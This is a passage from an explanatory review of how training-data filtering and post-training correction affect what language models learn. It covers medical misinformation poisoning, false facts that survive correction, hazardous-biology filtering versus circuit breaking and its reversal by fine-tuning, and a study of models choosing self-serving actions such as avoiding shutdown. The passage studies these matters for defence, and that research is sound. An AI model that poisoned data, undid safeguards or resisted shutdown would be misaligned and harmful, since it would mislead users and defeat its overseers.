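Fernandez and colleagues proposed another approach, which filters copies of patient images out of one generator's output and trains a second generator only on the images that remain. The second generator never trains directly on real patient images, but any copies the filter misses become part of its training data. Dar and colleagues caution that the approach can reduce image quality.

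Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one training example can affect the trained model. Adding or removing one example can change the probability of any given training result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a very small probability of failure. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The training program enforces the limit by capping each example's influence on every update and adding random noise.

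Wang and colleagues measured how differential privacy affects memorization and accuracy in a masked autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10. Without it, the memorization score was 0.307 and a linear probe classified 69.4% of images correctly. At ε = 20, the score was 0.182 and accuracy was 54.2%. At ε = 8, they were 0.107 and 33.7%. The formal guarantee is still weak at ε = 8, even though accuracy has fallen by half, because one training image can still change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 3,000. Accuracy may fall less with a much larger training set, because the same noise then has less effect on the average update. The team also had to use smaller batches than the method was designed for.

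This defence is likely to reduce accuracy most for small groups of patients. Suppose the program caps each patient's contribution to an update at 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 20. If 1,000 patients in the batch have a common disease and their contributions agree, they add up to 1,000, and the noise hardly matters. Ten patients with a rare disease can contribute at most 10, which is less than the typical noise. The noise obscures small signals whether they come from one patient's private details or from a rare disease that the model should learn. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so a hospital using this defence would have to measure separately how well the model recognises rare diseases.

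## Language model experiments: changing the training data or correcting the model afterwards

Because the loss for text has no term for truth, a language model learns falsehoods as readily as facts. If 2% of the training passages that recommend a dose of some drug recommend a fatal one, the model minimizes its loss by giving the fatal dose a probability of 2% after the opening of such a passage. If one kind of website recommends the fatal dose in 80% of its passages, the probability that minimizes the loss after an opening in that site's style is 80%. Learning to predict accurate instructions for something dangerous lowers the loss in the same way.

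Developers can remove such text before pre-training, or correct the trained model with further training, often called post-training. Many do both. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of the training text and later training the model on data about the principles it should follow. Correction is easier to repeat because it doesn't require pre-training the model again. But it may only make unwanted output less likely and leave the underlying knowledge in the parameters. Several groups have investigated this by training models that differ only in part of their data.

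### A small amount of medical misinformation

In a 2025 Nature Medicine study, Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University trained language models on altered copies of The Pile, a large public text collection. According to the technology site TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on one of these fields with false articles written by a language model. The resulting models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

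The team then reduced the amount of misinformation. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This is a large effect for so little text, but it does not support Tangermann's headline claim that the whole model becomes compromised. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level. Models trained on unaltered text also make mistakes, so the 4.8% increase is the more useful figure.

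The altered models scored about as well as the others on five standard medical benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. A benchmark that covers all of medicine has few questions on any one topic. If misinformation about vaccines makes a model miss one more question in 1,000, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. To detect the damage, developers would need questions about the specific false claim, which they may not know about. Instruction tuning, a common form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, did not repair the damage.

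### Correcting a false fact

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied correction using facts that are easier to check. They further trained eight existing models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 per country. They trained a second copy of each model in the same way on true statements, so any difference between the copies would come from the content.

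In direct tests, the models trained on falsehoods preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. The team also tested each model in a game. A program shows eight cities and asks the model seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule then picks a city based on the answers. With the models trained on falsehoods, the rule picked the false capital in only 3% to 21% of games, so the direct test greatly overstated how often the falsehood would decide the outcome. The direct test also did not reveal that the share of correct picks was 3 to 26 percentage points lower than for the models trained on true statements, partly because the rule often picked a city that was neither the true capital nor the false one.

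The team then corrected one model by training it on the true capitals. Afterwards, the model preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the game picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, no better than chance. A model that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

The model seems to have lost the ability to answer this kind of question at all, since it answered "true" to about half the questions, whatever the correct answer was. This does not mean that the falsehoods were still hidden in the model, as the game picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. The result comes from three runs of one model and depended on replacing the true statements with false ones in the first round of training. When the team added the false statements alongside the true ones, the score after correction was 82.7%, with no consistent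 difference from the comparison model. Web text usually contains both true and false versions of a claim, so the milder result may be more typical.

After further training on text that left out these countries, the model gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. A developer therefore cannot count on a falsehood fading as the model learns about other things.

### Removing hazardous biology before training

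Dangerous knowledge is a different problem because the developer wants the model not to have it at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text. For others, they replaced documents related to biological weapons with other text to keep the amount of training data the same.

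The filter had up to two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 papers on the subject. Over 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove.

The strong version skips the second stage and removes every document that the word list catches, about 8% of the documents in the main part of training. Filtering with both stages used less than 1% as much compute as training.

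The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so the team first removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a network's internal representations of harmful text and is meant to preserve the rest. When the prompt included all the answer options, circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge somewhat better than filtering. When it didn't, filtering worked better and reduced the score to the level of guessing. A developer who tested only the finished models would have had little reason to prefer one method over the other.

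The filtered and corrected models differed once the team trained them further on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to the hazardous biology. This training quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the subject. The knowledge must therefore have remained in the corrected model's parameters, and circuit breaking had only made it harder to use.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, as someone might do after downloading a model with public parameters. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models resisted for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. That is only about 0.06% of the amount of text used in the original training, and the researchers acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect getting good text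 on a truly dangerous subject to be the harder part. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder but does not prevent it.

### Removing words instead of documents

A model can learn from short passages in documents about something else. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it while keeping the related knowledge of biology. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

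The most thorough version replaces each medical token with a placeholder and does not train the model to predict it. The largest model trained this way had the same loss on medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to using about one thirtieth of the compute. When the two methods reduced medical ability equally, removing tokens did less harm to the model's ability in biology.

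Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger ones, though 1.8 billion parameters is small by current standards. The loss on medical text may exaggerate the effect, because it measures what the filter prevents the model from learning. The team therefore tested the largest models on questions from Indian and US medical exams, and the filtered models scored close to chance.

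They also compared filtering with RMU, a method that tries to make a trained model forget a subject by pushing its representations of that subject towards random values. To recover its medical ability, the largest model treated with RMU needed only about one thirteenth as much medical text as the one trained without medical tokens. The gap grew with model size. This agrees with the circuit-breaking result, which came from a different subject and correction method.

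### What filtering costs

Filters also remove harmless text. In the last part of training for O'Brien and colleagues' models, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%, because it classified nearly half of the documents caught by the list as acceptable. The team found no loss of ability outside biology on standard benchmarks, but the medical misinformation study shows how much such benchmarks can miss. Rathi and Radford found a slight loss in biology and none in less related subjects.

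Removing training text may reduce a model's general performance more as computing power grows faster than the supply of text. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters that select text for quality rather than safety. They found that, for any given collection of text, a developer with enough computing power does best without a filter. Their result concerns general performance, so a safety filter may still be worthwhile, but developers should expect to lose some of that performance.

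The models trained without medical data still answered health questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, so they needed post-training to refuse such questions. Rathi and Radford trained each model to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained without medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

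The researchers suggest that refusal was easier to learn after token removal because the model only had to recognise words it had never been trained to predict. A drawback is that the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not rely on this method to allow one forbidden subject and block another.

### Information in the prompt

Filtering the training data cannot stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models each question with the relevant summary, which contained the answer. The filtered models answered well, while models with circuit breaking, a post-training method, resisted this attack. Combining the two methods also helped against several other attacks, but no combination withstood both further training and a supplied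 passage.

This weakness matters most for models that can search the web. However, a person could usually find the same dangerous information with a search, so the model may add little. The team also sees a possible benefit for companies that keep their models' parameters private. They could train a model without the hazardous knowledge and give only trusted users access to a database that contains it.

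False information in a prompt can also mislead a model. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study in which researchers sent more than a million prompts to nine leading models. Some prompts contained real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice. Removing every false claim from the training text would not have prevented the error, because the false claim was in the prompt. To avoid the error, the model would have had to check the note against what it had learned.

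### Text about how AI systems behave

Some training text describes AI systems, including fictional machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text influences a model told to act as an AI assistant. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on at least 550 billion tokens each. One received ordinary text, and another received text filtered with a word list to remove most discussion of AI. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents describing AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations.

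The team then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one that would serve an AI's own interests, such as avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios were drawn from articles and others from textbooks. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in the article scenarios, but the team wrote none for the textbook scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the unacceptable action before post-training.

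| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much greater effect than removing text, and the effect extended to the textbook scenarios. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. Random guessing between two options would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% could come from models with hardly any preference. Bad examples also made no difference on the textbook scenarios.

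All four models then received the same post-training, which included more than two million example conversations. When a prompt asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the unacceptable action in 34% of the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Post-training therefore improved the model trained on ordinary text but did not remove the difference between the two. It also made the model trained on bad examples choose the unacceptable action less often than the one trained on ordinary text, so early exposure to bad behaviour can leave a model easier to correct.

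The comparison is not entirely fair to post-training, because its safety examples mostly concerned abusive language and dangerous requests, while the artificial documents concerned deception and the pursuit of power, which the scenarios also tested. The good examples may have worked better because they were more relevant, not because they came earlier. Adding them only in the last tenth of pre-training gave most of the benefit, which suggests that an early start was not essential. The examples lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points. In the scenarios, the model only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

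Filtering has worked less well against abusive language and willingness to help with harmful requests. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes scoring training text for harm and rewriting some harmful passages to explain the danger, so that the model keeps useful facts. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project, the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt with further training. They suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text. Models may even need examples of harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it. The results with AI scenarios only partly fit this explanation, because removing text about AI did reduce the unacceptable choices.

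### Who decides what to remove

Before unwanted material can be filtered out, someone has to define it. O'Brien and colleagues based their definition on an existing benchmark and its collection of papers, and say they did not try to decide where the boundary should be. This is hard to decide in a subject like virology, where the same paper may help both a vaccine developer and someone planning an attack. A biologist would have to judge how much each kind of document adds to the danger and how much removing it would hinder legitimate research.

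Language models now do much of the labelling. Rathi and Radford used them to decide which of another network's internal features were medical, then labelled tokens by how strongly they activated those features. They chose the cut-offs mostly by inspecting the results. A smaller classifier trained on these labels reached an F₁ score of 0.894, which combines the share of medical tokens it finds with the share of tokens it selects for removal that are medical. If the two shares are equal, the classifier misses about 11% of medical tokens, and about 11% of the tokens it removes are not medical. These errors are measured against the automatic labels, which also contain mistakes, so specialists would still need to check samples of both the removed and the remaining text.

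A false claim can also be hard to define. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom they had charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on different versions of the story. The claim about arrests appeared in 58% of the models' answers when the text gave the correct number, 24, but called the cases arrests for arson, and in none when the text gave the inflated number but described the charges correctly. Checking the text only for the wrong number would therefore have missed the version that led models to repeat the false claim.

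Medical knowledge also changes. TechSpot notes that even PubMed, the main index of medical research, includes treatments that doctors have since abandoned. A filter that accepts every published paper would keep these treatments, but removing every outdated paper would also delete the history of how doctors learned better.

Alber and colleagues instead proposed checking the medical statements in a model's answers against a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. The team's medical centre, NYU Langone, reports that this caught 91.9% of the harmful content from the altered models. At that rate, about 81 of every 1,000 harmful answers would still reach the user. The checker can be updated without retraining the model, but experts have to decide which relationships belong in the database and revise them as the evidence changes.
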